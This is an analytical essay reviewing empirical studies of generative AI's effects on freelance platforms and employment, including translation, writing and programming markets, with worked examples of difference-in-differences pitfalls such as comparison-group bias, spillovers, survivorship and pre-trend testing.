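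An average across writing jobs can't show whether ChatGPT helped anyone. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, studied thirteen markets on a large freelance platform, beginning with translation and web development. Their data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release to avoid holiday effects and early reactions. They compared these freelancers with others in construction design, matched by experience, prices, ratings and number of past jobs.

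Translators accepted 9.0% fewer jobs than the comparison group and earned 29.7% less. Web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. Qiao, Rui and Xiong attribute the difference to how much of a typical job ChatGPT could do. It could do most of a translation, but in 2023 it could only help with parts of a website, which made developers faster without replacing them.

The earnings percentages have the same problem with zeros. Only about a fifth of the months in the data on translators include any translation job. The share of a translator's jobs that were translation, which counts as zero in months without any, fell by 5.7 percentage points. If a translator's chance of having any translation income fell by about as much, measuring earnings in cents would change the estimated loss from 29.7% to about 46%.

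The estimated size of the effects also depends on the method, though their direction stayed the same. When Qiao, Rui and Xiong let each market follow its own time trend, the translators' loss of earnings shrank to 24% and the developers' gain to 47%. When they used a synthetic control, which compares the treated group with a weighted mix of construction designers chosen to match its earlier path, the loss was 15% and the gain was 23%.

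The comparison group is a greater worry. Ten of the thirteen markets gained relative to construction design, among them law, marketing and financial planning. Photographers accepted 24% more jobs, and if their earnings coefficient is read in the same way as the translators', ChatGPT nearly tripled their earnings. More likely, demand for construction design was falling. Interest rates were rising throughout this period, which tends to hurt building. Falling demand in the comparison group would make the developers' estimated gain too large and the translators' estimated loss too small.

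This affects the ranking of markets less than the individual estimates, because every market is compared with the same occupation, construction design. Writing, translation and language tutoring rank lowest whatever happened in that occupation. So the study gives fairly good evidence that translators did worse than web developers after ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT raised developers' earnings.

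These figures also don't measure freelancers' total income. Qiao, Rui and Xiong count only jobs in a freelancer's main field, and about 35% of the jobs that translators accepted were in other fields. Their study therefore records a loss of translation income even if a translator made up for it by editing or transcribing on the same platform. Like the Upwork studies, it also omits work for clients outside the platform. These studies overstate the loss of income if freelancers replace some of their lost platform work elsewhere, but they understate the loss in dollars if freelancers' private clients also switched to ChatGPT.

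### The inflection point

Qiao, Rui and Xiong argue that translators and developers were at different stages of the same process. In their model, *n* freelancers offer the same service, and AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a job. AI has two effects as *a* grows. A freelancer's cost per job falls from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, because AI does part of the work. But some clients now do the whole job with AI, so the size of the market, S(*a*), shrinks. The price clients pay is S(*a*) minus *b* times the total number of jobs that freelancers do. Solving the model gives the number of jobs for each freelancer:

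q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

This number rises with *a* as long as the cost saving outweighs the loss of clients, that is, while S′(*a*) + *c* is above zero. Qiao, Rui and Xiong assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster. The two effects therefore balance at only one value of *a*, which they call the inflection point. Each improvement in AI increases freelancers' jobs and profit before that point and reduces both after it.

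For example, let *c* be 40 and S(*a*) be 100 − 60*a*², in units that make the denominator 1. Without AI, each freelancer does 60 jobs. The number peaks at about 67 when AI can do a third of the tasks, returns to 60 at two thirds, and falls to 40 when AI can do all of them.

The developers' gain doesn't establish Qiao, Rui and Xiong's conclusion that AI had not yet reached the inflection point for web development. In the example, if ChatGPT had raised *a* from zero to one half in a single step, each freelancer would have gone from 60 jobs to 65, even though *a* had already passed the peak at one third. A gain after a large jump in ability therefore doesn't show that the next improvement will also help.

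To test their model, Qiao, Rui and Xiong estimated separate effects for ChatGPT's release and for GPT-4, a stronger language model that OpenAI added in March 2023. Under their model, a market that lost from ChatGPT's release could not gain from GPT-4, and none did. But only three markets had lost from ChatGPT's release, so the prediction had few chances to fail. Four others, including law and financial planning, gained from ChatGPT's release, but GPT-4's further effect on them was negative, which they interpret as these markets crossing the inflection point. GPT-4's effect on jobs was too small to distinguish from zero in two of those four markets and only weakly significant in the other two.

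This account is an untested conjecture, but it shows how an average effect can mislead. If half the freelancers on a platform lose 20% of their income to AI and the other half gain 20%, the average effect is zero. If more of them worked in an occupation that loses income, such as translation, the average would be a loss. The average would also change over time as AI passed the turning point in more occupations. The markets that gained in 2023 did so with models that are now long out of date, so those results are weak evidence about programmers or lawyers in 2026.

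Exposure scores have the same problem. Suppose that occupations with scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 see incomes change by 0%, +10% and −10%. A linear regression on these points estimates a loss of 12.5% per unit of exposure, which implies that the middle group did 5% worse than the unexposed one, when it actually did 10% better.

### Contracts up to March 2026

The longest of these studies relies on such a straight line. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. They assigned each freelancer the alpha exposure score of her job category. This score counts only tasks that a language model can speed up by itself. Translation scores highest, at 0.8, and the main estimates compare it with a category that scores zero.

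After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% relative to an unexposed one. In the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026, the gap was 9.6%. The relative loss therefore lasted more than three years and grew, which the studies from 2023 were too early to show.

These figures probably understate the fall in the number of contracts. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts a freelancer had in a quarter, which is zero in 52% of cases and averages 0.646. If a randomly chosen 11% of freelancers had lost all their contracts to AI, the number of contracts would have fallen by 11%, but the average outcome would have fallen by only about 0.07, which would count as a 7% fall under the paper's method.

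The exposure scores may also bias the estimated loss for translators. Under the 2023 ratings, graphic designers score 0.000 and most software developers 0.053. Designers therefore count as unexposed, although Hui and colleagues found that they had lost work to image generators, and developers count as close to unexposed in a period when AI became able to write a great deal of code. The estimated loss for translators is too small if AI reduced demand for these groups, and too large if AI made developers more productive and brought them more contracts.

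The way Siddiq and Zhang chose their freelancers would also produce a later fall even without AI. From 201,857 profiles, they kept the roughly 50,000 people who had opened at least one contract in 2022, so everyone in the sample was active just before or around ChatGPT's release. Some of them would have stopped freelancing afterwards anyway, and the sample leaves out the newcomers who would normally have replaced them.

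The comparison cancels out a fall that is equal in every category, but not one that differs between categories. Suppose that, with or without AI, 30% of translators and 20% of designers give up freelancing within a year. Of 100 people active in each group in 2022, 70 translators and 80 designers remain a year later. Translators would then appear to have lost 12.5% relative to designers, starting almost exactly when ChatGPT was released. The gap would also widen each year, as the measured effect does. If people instead leave exposed categories more slowly than others, the comparison would understate any loss caused by AI.

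Trends before 2022 provide a partial check on whether differences in turnover explain the result. A category with faster turnover should also show a steeper rise before 2022, because many of the people active that year had only just started. Siddiq and Zhang found no statistically significant difference in earlier trends for the number of contracts. The typical deviation was about a quarter the size of the main estimate, so some bias is possible, but differences in turnover could explain the whole result only if they had little visible effect on the earlier trends.

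Survivorship bias is a more serious problem here than in the early studies. The profiles date from March 2026, more than three years after the release, and omit anyone who had closed an account by then. If exposed freelancers were more likely to leave for good, their absence hides part of the group's loss. Selecting people who were active in 2022 may exaggerate that loss, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

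### What clients pay for

Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether clients now care less about a freelancer's skills and more about her price. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer gets, using four groups of information: how she describes herself, her education and past employment, her reputation on Upwork, and her hourly rate. They then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the groups. This method runs the model with all sixteen combinations of the groups and credits each group with the average change in the prediction from adding it.

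In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of the three groups that describe skills and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to an unexposed category, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. These percentages refer to predicted contracts, not to the weight clients give to skills. The four contributions must add up to the prediction, so when demand for translators falls, their total has to fall by about as much. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline follows mechanically from the loss of contracts. The only new information is how the change is divided among the four groups, in particular the rise for price.

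Even that division is hard to interpret. A translator's description of herself includes her job title and skills, so the model's predictions can depend on her occupation. If clients stop hiring translators, the word "translator" starts to predict fewer contracts, and the contribution of self-description falls. This would happen even if the clients who still hire translators chose among them as before.

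Siddiq and Zhang ran a more direct test by comparing freelancers in the same market. They divided the sample in half by the strength of each person's profile before ChatGPT, and again by hourly rate. In the last four quarters, the lead of freelancers with strong profiles over those with weak ones had narrowed by 10.3% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and demand had shifted from expensive to cheap freelancers by 7.9% more. Both results fit the explanation that AI makes freelancers more interchangeable. If that explanation is right, earnings in exposed work have fallen by more than the number of contracts, because more of the remaining contracts go to people who charge less.

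The statistical evidence for this shift is weaker than the number of freelancers suggests. Exposure varies only among 102 job categories, but the study's usual standard errors treat each freelancer as an independent case. So Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. For the last four quarters, 16.7% of the shuffles produced a change in the gap between strong and weak profiles, in either direction, at least as large as the real narrowing, and 12.4% produced a shift by price at least as large as the real one. Only 0.5% produced both patterns together, in the predicted direction and at least as large.

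## Studies of job postings, competition and effects on the comparison group

Freelancer profiles that researchers collect years later omit everyone who has closed an account. Job postings don't have this gap, because they record the work clients want to buy, regardless of who does it. Three studies, each sorting jobs in a different way, compared postings on freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT's release. All three found that postings for the most exposed work fell by 20% to 25% relative to other work.

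### Three ways of sorting the jobs

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped skills that clients often request together into 15 clusters. They then classified each cluster as manual-intensive (such as audio and video editing), automation-prone (such as writing and engineering) or image production. After ChatGPT's release, automation-prone postings fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive ones. After the release of image generators, postings for image work fell by 17%.

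The main weakness is that the comparison relies on a few broad kinds of work. Suppose a fashion for short videos raised manual-intensive postings by 5% in 2023 and had no effect on writing postings. ChatGPT's true effect would then be a fall of 17%, not the estimated 21%. Demirci and colleagues also used Google searches to measure how much people associated ChatGPT with each kind of job, and demand fell more where the association was stronger. A boom in video alone wouldn't produce that pattern among the automation-prone jobs. But people may also search more for ChatGPT alongside a job because they have read that the job is disappearing.

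Broad groups also hide the difference between jobs that AI can take over and jobs that it speeds up. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, therefore sorted more than 3 million postings into 116 clusters by the skills that clients requested, and gave each cluster one of three labels:

- In substitutable work, somebody without expertise could use a language model to reach a similar quality. This label covers 12 clusters, mostly writing and translation.
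- Complementary work still needs an expert, but a language model could cut the expert's time by at least half. The 59 clusters include much of software development.
- In unaffected work, the model would save even an expert less than half the time. There are 45 of these clusters.

Postings for substitutable work fell by about 25% relative to unaffected work. Within this group, postings for Western European translation fell by 23% and those for writing "About Us" pages by 59%. Postings for complementary work showed no clear change on average, but those for machine learning rose by 24% and those for AI-powered chatbots by 179%.

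The loss was also concentrated in short jobs. Postings for substitutable work expected to last up to three weeks fell by about 25%, while the estimated fall for jobs of 18 to 52 weeks was 6%, too small to distinguish from zero. In complementary work, postings for novices fell by about 15%. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' own junior staff may have become productive enough with AI to need less outside help.

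The estimated 25% loss is imprecise because there are only 12 substitutable clusters, and the data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Two of the researchers and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labelled the clusters in 2024, considering only what language models could do in November 2022. But by 2024 it was widely known that writers and translators had been losing work. If this made them readier to label a declining cluster substitutable, the estimated loss is too large. Using labellers who knew nothing about later demand would have avoided this problem.

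The unaffected group also includes graphic design and illustration, which ChatGPT couldn't do at its release but image generators could. If a third of the unaffected clusters were design work and these lost 17% of their postings after November 2022, the figure Demirci and colleagues found for image work, correcting for this would raise the estimated loss in substitutable work from about 25% to 29%.

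In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) excluded image work from their main analysis, which covers 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023. They found no significant effect of image generators on postings for image work, so it's unclear whether the exclusion is needed. They used software to group the 1.6 million jobs into 1,082 submarkets by required skills. They then gave each skill the language-model exposure score of the occupation closest to it in meaning, using the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Submarkets above a median score formed the affected group.

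In affected submarkets, postings fell by 20% relative to other submarkets, bids by 15% and the value of completed contracts by 27%. Liu and colleagues report 22.1%, 16.8% and 31.5%, but these are changes in logarithms, which overstate percentage falls of this size. The contract value figure is the least reliable because some months have no contracts.

The cutoff was the median of the matched occupations. Nearly all online freelancing is desk work, so most submarkets were above it. This put 917 submarkets in the affected group and left only about 165 for comparison. The estimates hold up under other cutoffs, but they depend heavily on what happened in those few comparison submarkets.

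| Study | Affected work | Comparison | Relative change in postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Automation-prone jobs, such as writing and engineering | Manual-intensive jobs | −21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | 12 substitutable clusters | 45 unaffected clusters | −25% |
| Liu and colleagues | 917 submarkets with higher exposure | About 165 with lower exposure | −20% |

The agreement among the three studies is reassuring, but less so than agreement among three independent experiments would be, because the studies cover nearly the same months. Anything else that reduced demand for writing in early 2023 would affect the results of all three.

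### More bids for fewer jobs

Freelancers didn't leave the exposed markets as fast as clients did. In Demirci and colleagues' study, applications per automation-prone posting rose by 8.57%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If each posting still leads to at most one hire, a freelancer who sends the same number of applications as before can expect to win about 8% fewer jobs. Some of the increase may come from each freelancer applying to more postings, because chatbots make applications quicker to write.

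Liu and colleagues found that competition increased most in programming. The table converts their estimates to percentages. "Other exposed work" includes writing and translation.

| Change relative to less exposed submarkets | Programming | Other exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | −18% | −21% |
| Bids | −8% | −21% |
| Bids per job | +22% | +9% |

In other exposed work, postings and bids fell by the same percentage, so bids per job should have stayed the same instead of rising by 9%. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues add one to each count before taking logarithms, which understates the fall in postings in submarkets that have few of them. Despite this discrepancy, the columns clearly show that clients cut back about equally on both kinds of work, but freelancers kept bidding for programming jobs.

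Newly registered freelancers showed no sign of favouring programming more than other exposed work. Liu and colleagues concluded that established freelancers had moved into programming because ChatGPT let people write code without years of training. They had a strong incentive to move, since programming jobs on the platform paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs.

To test this, they followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. The programming content of the jobs they bid on rose by 2.3 percentage points more for freelancers who used to bid only on exposed work than for those who had never bid on it. This is a modest shift, since the average was around 31%. The difference was 7.0 points among freelancers with a perfect rating and 1.4 among the rest, most of whom had no rating. Among those who had earned nothing before ChatGPT, the programming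 share fell slightly. Because the sample leaves out people who stopped bidding, it can't show how many writers gave up instead of learning to code.

Liu and colleagues also report that freelancers who stayed in exposed work without changing skills lost 20.8% of their monthly income, while those who moved towards programming had no significant loss. This doesn't show that a typical writer could have avoided the loss by switching, because the people who switched already had better ratings and higher earnings per bid and might have coped better anyway. Someone who tried programming, won no work and went back to writing may also be counted among those who stayed.

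### A 21% fall in postings and a 5% fall in earnings

Hui and colleagues estimated that writers on Upwork earned 5.2% less because of ChatGPT, much less than the 21% fall in postings. Both figures can be right, because a fall in advertised work need not reduce earnings by the same percentage.

Many postings never lead to a contract. If 1,000 postings used to produce 400 contracts and 790 now produce 360, postings have fallen by 21% but contracts by only 10%. This could happen if the clients who switched to ChatGPT were mostly undecided and had often hired nobody.

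The jobs that remain may also pay more. Demirci and colleagues found that they were more complex, and The Decoder reports that clients' budgets rose by 5.71%. Combined with 21% fewer postings, this means the total budget on offer fell by 16.5% (0.79 × 1.0571 ≈ 0.835).

Fewer people may share that smaller sum. Suppose 100 writers used to earn $100 each from those jobs, and 12 of them close their accounts. The other 88 share $8,350 and earn about $95 each, a loss of 5%. A study of postings would measure the full 16.5% fall in spending, while a study of surviving accounts would measure only the 5% loss. Regular clients may reduce that loss further by giving a writer more work without advertising it.

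The two estimates also use different comparison groups and periods. Hui and colleagues have only five months of data after the release, compared with eight for Demirci and colleagues. The 5.2% fall in income that Hui and colleagues report depends on how they treated months without income, so their alternative estimate for the number of jobs, a fall of 14%, may be the better comparison.

### OpenAI and Upwork's joint study

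Most of these data end in 2023. OpenAI and Upwork published more recent research in November 2026, comparing what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do and examining how demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows. They found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways.

Counts of job postings by category can overstate the loss of work when a job moves from one category to another. A company that used to advertise for someone to write its help pages might now advertise for someone to build a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Someone still has to write and check the answers, but the posting is now counted under software. The count for writing falls by a whole posting, although only part of the writing work has disappeared.

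According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same subcategory and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts on which freelancers recorded any time, those related to AI had about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore probably pay mostly for more work, although fixed-price and hourly projects are different samples.

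In contrast to this small difference in hourly rates, Upwork reported in 2025 that freelancers doing AI-related work earned over 40% more per hour. Differences in the kinds of work being compared could explain most of the gap. Suppose programmers charge $50 an hour and writers $25, whether or not the job involves AI. If 80% of AI-related jobs but only 20% of other jobs are programming, the average rate is $45 for AI-related work and $30 for the rest. AI-related work then pays 50% more on average, even though no freelancer would earn more per hour by adding AI to her work. Comparing jobs within the same subcategory removes most of this effect.

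Even the 52% is an association, not a causal effect, as MakhanaMornings also notes. Clients with large, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI, in which case project size would explain the mention of AI. The comparison also covers only projects that clients still advertise, so writers who lost small jobs to AI appear in neither group.

Both companies have an interest in the answer. OpenAI sells the product that may be replacing freelancers, and it benefits if the public believes that AI creates work. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it needs investors to believe that clients will keep hiring. It had already called the replacement of freelancers by AI "limited and transitional" in its 2025 report. With its results for the second quarter of 2026, it lowered its revenue forecast for the year again, from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, and its shares fell by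 roughly 20%, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Upwork assumed faster automation by AI in the new forecast. It is also a customer of OpenAI and has described itself as becoming an "OpenAI shop", according to a company profile that Moomoo republished.

These interests make the choice of comparison the most important thing to check, since data from the same platform can produce a premium of 40% or 1.5% depending on the comparison. They give less reason to doubt the numbers themselves, because the companies have records of budgets and hours that outside researchers can't collect from public profiles, and neither company would probably have chosen to advertise a premium of 1.5%. Independent researchers have ties to the industry as well. Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote Teutloff and colleagues' study, had a position at OpenAI, although she took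 part as an individual.

### When AI also changes the comparison group's income

Spillovers are especially likely on a freelance platform, because freelancers can bid for work in several categories and clients buy from several. Researchers can't detect these spillovers by checking the earlier months in an event study, because they begin only when generative AI becomes available.

In an invented example, there are as many writers as video editors, and each earns $1,000 a month. Without AI, neither group's income would have changed. AI reduces each writer's monthly income, including earnings from other work, by $200. The editors' income can then change in two ways.

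If writers who have lost clients start bidding for simple video jobs, video editors face more competition and might lose $50 each. But the money clients save on writing could also go to video, in which case editors might gain $50 each.

| | Change for a writer | Change for an editor | Difference-in-differences | Combined change for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | −$200 | $0 | −$200 | −$200 |
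| Writers bid for video work | −$200 | −$50 | −$150 | −$250 |
| Clients spend the savings on video | −$200 | +$50 | −$250 | −$150 |

The writers lose $200 in every row, but the estimate ranges from $150 to $250 and is smaller when freelancers as a whole lose more. It is $150 when displaced writers reduce the editors' income and $250 when clients move their spending to video.

A larger comparison group reduces the error in the writers' estimate. With ten times as many editors, the same extra competition would cost each of them only $5, and the estimate would be $195. Freelancers as a whole would still have lost the same amount, but each editor's loss would be too small to notice.

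Liu and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they compare 917 affected submarkets with only about 165 others. If all submarkets received equal numbers of bids and 1% of the bids in the affected submarkets moved to the comparison group, bids in the comparison group would rise by more than 5%. The fall in bids in the affected submarkets would then look larger than it was, and the increase in competition would look smaller. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that freelancers move between submarkets, and say they measure relative changes that include this movement. They consider postings less vulnerable to this movement because most clients come to the platform with a particular job in mind.

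Liu and colleagues count programming as exposed to AI, so the freelancers who switched to it mostly stayed within the affected group. These switches distort the comparison between programming and writing more than the comparison between exposed and unexposed work. If a programmer loses income because former writers undercut her, part of AI's effect on writing is measured as an effect on programming.

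It's harder to observe clients moving their spending. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, the typical unaffected cluster grew by about 17% after ChatGPT's release. Some of this growth could come from clients spending money they had saved on writing, but it could also be the platform's ordinary growth. Separating the two would require following individual clients, and Liu and colleagues found that clients on the platform they studied used it too sporadically for that.

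Researchers could more easily test whether displaced writers lowered incomes in the comparison group by comparing categories that shared many bidders with writing before ChatGPT with categories that shared almost none. If incomes later fell more in the categories that shared many bidders, displaced writers would be a likely reason. Dropping those categories would reduce this bias, but the remaining ones would have less in common with writing and might follow different trends for other reasons.

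### From a relative loss to a total loss

Even without spillovers from writers or their clients, a relative estimate can't show how much income AI removed in total, because the month effects in the regression also absorb any effect AI has on all freelancers alike. If AI cut every freelancer's income by 10% and writers' income by a further 20%, the regression would estimate a 20% loss for writers. Their true loss would be 28%, since 20% off the remaining 90% leaves 72%. If AI had instead raised everyone's income by 10% before the further 20% loss for writers, the estimate would still be 20%, but writers would have lost only 12%.

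Teutloff and colleagues found that the number of substitutable postings fell by 7%, but they estimate a decline of about 25% relative to unaffected work. Most of the difference arises because unaffected work grew. The regression also weights clusters equally, regardless of size, and the typical substitutable cluster shrank by about 11%, more than the 7% fall in total postings.

The 25% therefore means that substitutable work had a quarter fewer postings than if it had grown like unaffected work, not a quarter fewer than before. If AI caused some of the growth in unaffected work, for instance because people used ChatGPT to start businesses that then needed logos, that growth is a poor guide to what writers would have gained without AI.

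Liu and colleagues nevertheless convert their relative estimate into a total. The average affected submarket had $2,030 of contracts a month after ChatGPT's release. They calculate that it would have had $2,964 without the release, and multiply the $934 difference by 12 months and 917 submarkets to get an annual loss of about $10.3 million. Converting the logarithm correctly reduces this to about $8.3 million. Either figure is a total loss only if AI had no effect on the other submarkets. If AI raised spending there, the affected submarkets lost less than either figure, and the platform as a whole lost even less.

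The same caution applies to adding up losses across an economy. If each copywriter loses $100 a month relative to plumbers, multiplying by the number of copywriters doesn't give the national loss. The clients who saved that money may spend it on something else, possibly plumbing. Estimating the national total requires either a direct estimate of how AI affected the comparison group or a model of where the money went, in which case the total is only as reliable as the model.

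### Lost jobs appear in the data before new ones

Money and workers also take time to move. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that payroll statistics capture job losses at existing companies quickly but new jobs at young companies late. Both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI systems, so they too have a stake in the subject.

A company that already has customers and a support team can use AI to answer support requests as soon as it sets up the software. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a program still has to test it, find customers and get approvals, and she may do this alone for a year or more before hiring anybody. Suppose AI eliminates 100 jobs in January and leads founders to start companies that will eventually employ 60 people. Payroll data will show a loss of 100 jobs until those founders start hiring, although the eventual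 net loss is 40.

Esposito and Zhang compare this with the spread of computers. Between 1978 and 1998, American firms founded before 1978 lost a net 5.7 million jobs, while firms founded later gained 43.1 million. Someone who followed only the older firms would have seen two decades of decline. But young firms create many jobs in any period, so the totals don't show that computers were responsible for either change.

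A comparison between industries is more relevant. By 1982, older firms had lost more employment in industries with greater exposure to automation patents. The extra loss was 5.0% of the industry's 1978 employment for each standard deviation of exposure. The standard error was 1.8 percentage points, so this loss is well established. Younger firms had made up almost none of it, with an estimated gain of 0.8%. By 1998, the estimates were a 9.4% loss at older firms and a 5.9% gain at younger ones, but both standard errors were larger than 6 percentage points, so the later recovery could be due to chance.

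In Esposito and Zhang's model of AI, the effect on paid hours depends heavily on the speed of adoption. A sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, because existing businesses need time to expand and use the hours they have saved. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of one percent and then recover. The model therefore predicts almost no visible effect on payrolls so far. American data up to the first quarter of 2026 showed no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses. Esposito and Zhang point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls, so this result can't confirm their model.

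They also cite studies in which business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help with founding a company. Those studies count applications and registrations. A registered business may never hire anyone, and a copywriter who registers as a company after losing her job counts as much as a successful start-up.

On freelance platforms the delay is shorter for some new work, since a client can advertise a job that didn't exist the month before. Teutloff and colleagues could already see the boom in chatbot projects in 2023. But work for companies that don't exist yet can't appear in postings, and freelancers who stop bidding and start selling their own products disappear from the platform's records. Liu and colleagues also suggest that demand might fall and then recover as clients and freelancers adapt, but their data covered only nine months after the release, which was too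 short to show this.

The wider gap that Siddiq and Zhang found in the year to March 2026 could reflect both lost translation work and work that AI created elsewhere. New work can offset the total loss without helping translators who lost clients, because other people may get the new jobs.

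## Testing whether the groups would have moved together

Every relative estimate so far assumes parallel trends, and no data can prove that assumption, because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, split each event-study coefficient into two parts:

coefficient = effect of the treatment + difference in trends

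Before the release, AI's effect is zero, provided nobody reacted early, so the coefficient measures only the difference in trends between the groups. After the release, it measures the sum of that difference and AI's effect. If writers' income falls by 5% relative to editors', AI may have lowered it by 5%, AI may have had no effect while something else lowered it by 5%, or AI may have lowered it by 8% while something else raised it by 3%.

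Data from only one period before the release and one after can't show an earlier trend. Sun and Shapiro, in *Confounds and Pre-trend Testing*, call this case "just identified", meaning that the data are just sufficient to produce an estimate but not to test its assumptions. Every check therefore needs more periods, more groups or more information about the workers, and each can rule out only some of the other possible causes.

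### Earlier periods in an event study

The most common check is to look at the event-study coefficients from before ChatGPT's release. If writers' and editors' incomes moved together for the two years before it, an existing cause, such as a steady shift of writing jobs to cheaper countries, probably doesn't explain a gap that opens afterwards. A cause that began later still could. Sometimes the check fails, as it did when Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was rising before the launch.

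Even for older causes, passing the check can mean very little. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, warns that these tests often have low power, meaning they are unlikely to detect a real difference in trends. Researchers usually count the check as passed if no earlier coefficient differs significantly from zero. Noisy coefficients rarely do, so poor data make the check easier to pass.

Suppose ChatGPT has no effect, but writers' income falls by 1.5 percentage points a quarter relative to editors' for some other reason. If the study has only one coefficient from before the release, with a standard error of 1.5 points, the check will miss this trend about 83% of the time. Three quarters after the release, the same trend will produce an apparent loss of 4.5 points, which is three standard errors if the later estimates are equally precise. Most readers would take that as clear evidence that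 AI reduced writers' income.

To see how serious this problem is in published work, Roth searched three leading economics journals for event studies from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 12 papers with the data he needed. For each paper, he calculated how steep a steady difference in trends would have to be for the usual check to detect it half the time. In the worst case, a trend of that size would produce a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time. His sample may overstate the problem, since journals may prefer papers with no significant earlier trend, and weak tests are less likely to detect one.

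Discarding the studies that fail the check can leave a set that is more biased on average. An event study measures every period against the last one before the release. If writers' relative income had been falling for years but was unusually high in that last quarter, the earlier fall disappears from the graph and the study passes. The later losses then look too large because they are measured from a high point. In Roth's simulations, keeping only the results that passed the check increased the bias in the estimated average effect for ten of the 12 papers.

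A longer pre-period helps, partly because it gives a difference in trends more time to emerge, as the World Bank's blog Development Impact points out. But the extra years help only if the rival cause was active in them. American interest rates stayed near zero from 2012 to 2014, so income records from those years are of little use in judging whether a sharp rise in rates would hurt writers more than editors.

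Roth recommends that researchers calculate which trends their check could have detected. He also mentions a proposal by Bilinski and Hatfield to ask how large an earlier trend must be for the data to rule it out. Reporting that limit gives readers much more information than reporting "no significant pre-trend". In the example, even a coefficient of exactly zero would be compatible with a trend of up to 2.9 points a quarter, or almost 9 points after three quarters.

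### False treatment dates

Researchers can also run what economists call a placebo test, in which they pretend that ChatGPT came out at another time, such as November 2018, and repeat the analysis around that date. Any "effect" they find must have a cause other than ChatGPT.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran such a test on American employment. They ranked industries by how exposed their workers were to AI and compared the most exposed fifth with the rest. They did this separately for workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44, then subtracted the older group's result from the younger group's. This is a triple difference, which uses one difference-in-differences as the comparison for another. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by 16% between the year before ChatGPT and the end of 2025.

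The same ranking, applied to two earlier recessions and their aftermath, shows a fall of 15% after 2001 and 18% after 2008, when no company could have replaced workers with chatbots. In 30 windows outside the 2007–09 recession, almost all the changes were between a fall of 8% and a rise of 9%. These windows overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent trials, but they still make it unlikely that ordinary fluctuations explain the recent fall. A downturn in hiring could still explain it, since downturns have produced a gap of this size twice before.

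The similarity doesn't rule out an effect of AI either. After 2001 and 2008, exposed industries lost workers in both age groups. In the recent period, the estimate for older workers is a rise of about 2%, though it is too imprecise to exclude zero. Different causes can produce the same triple difference, so Meng and Chen don't conclude that AI had no part in it. Tests using false dates also cover only the kinds of shock that occurred in the years tested, and nothing between 2001 and 2019 resembles the end of the pandemic boom in online business.

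### The same months in other years

ChatGPT was released just before Christmas, when demand for freelance work changes anyway. If writers' income fell by 6% relative to editors' between November 2022 and February 2023, and by 4% over the same months a year earlier, subtracting the earlier fall leaves a fall of 2 percentage points.

This comparison accounts for any rival cause that recurs at the same time each year, such as holidays or marketing budgets that restart in January. But it depends on a typical reference year, and the winter of 2021–22 was not normal. If writers typically lose only 1% over those months, the loss to explain is 5% instead of 2%. Meng and Chen reduce this risk by averaging each calendar quarter over 2017 to 2019, so the seasonal pattern doesn't depend on a single year and excludes the pandemic.

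A comparison with earlier years can't remove the effect of a one-off change such as the rise in interest rates, so it works best alongside a comparison group. Hui and colleagues' year-on-year check uses it in place of one.

### Matching and synthetic controls

Matching, which Hui and colleagues also used, compares people with similar experience, prices or past income, so trends need to be parallel only among those people. If many writers were beginners, and beginners were losing clients in every occupation, matching by experience would remove that part of the gap, but not the part caused by a fall in demand for writing itself.

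Matching on past income can create a false effect. Suppose writers usually earn about $1,000 a month and editors about $1,500, but both incomes vary a lot from month to month. A researcher matches writers with editors who also earned $1,250 in November. Most of those writers have just had a good month, and most of those editors a bad one. In December the writers' income drops back and the editors' recovers, so the researcher finds a loss for writers that ChatGPT did not cause. Averaging income over a longer period before matching reduces this error.

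A synthetic control mixes several comparison groups to match how the affected group's income moved in the past. If writers' income fell by 3% in an earlier slump while editors' fell by 1% and photographers' by 5%, neither editors nor photographers alone are a good match for writers, but an equal mix of the two also fell by 3%.

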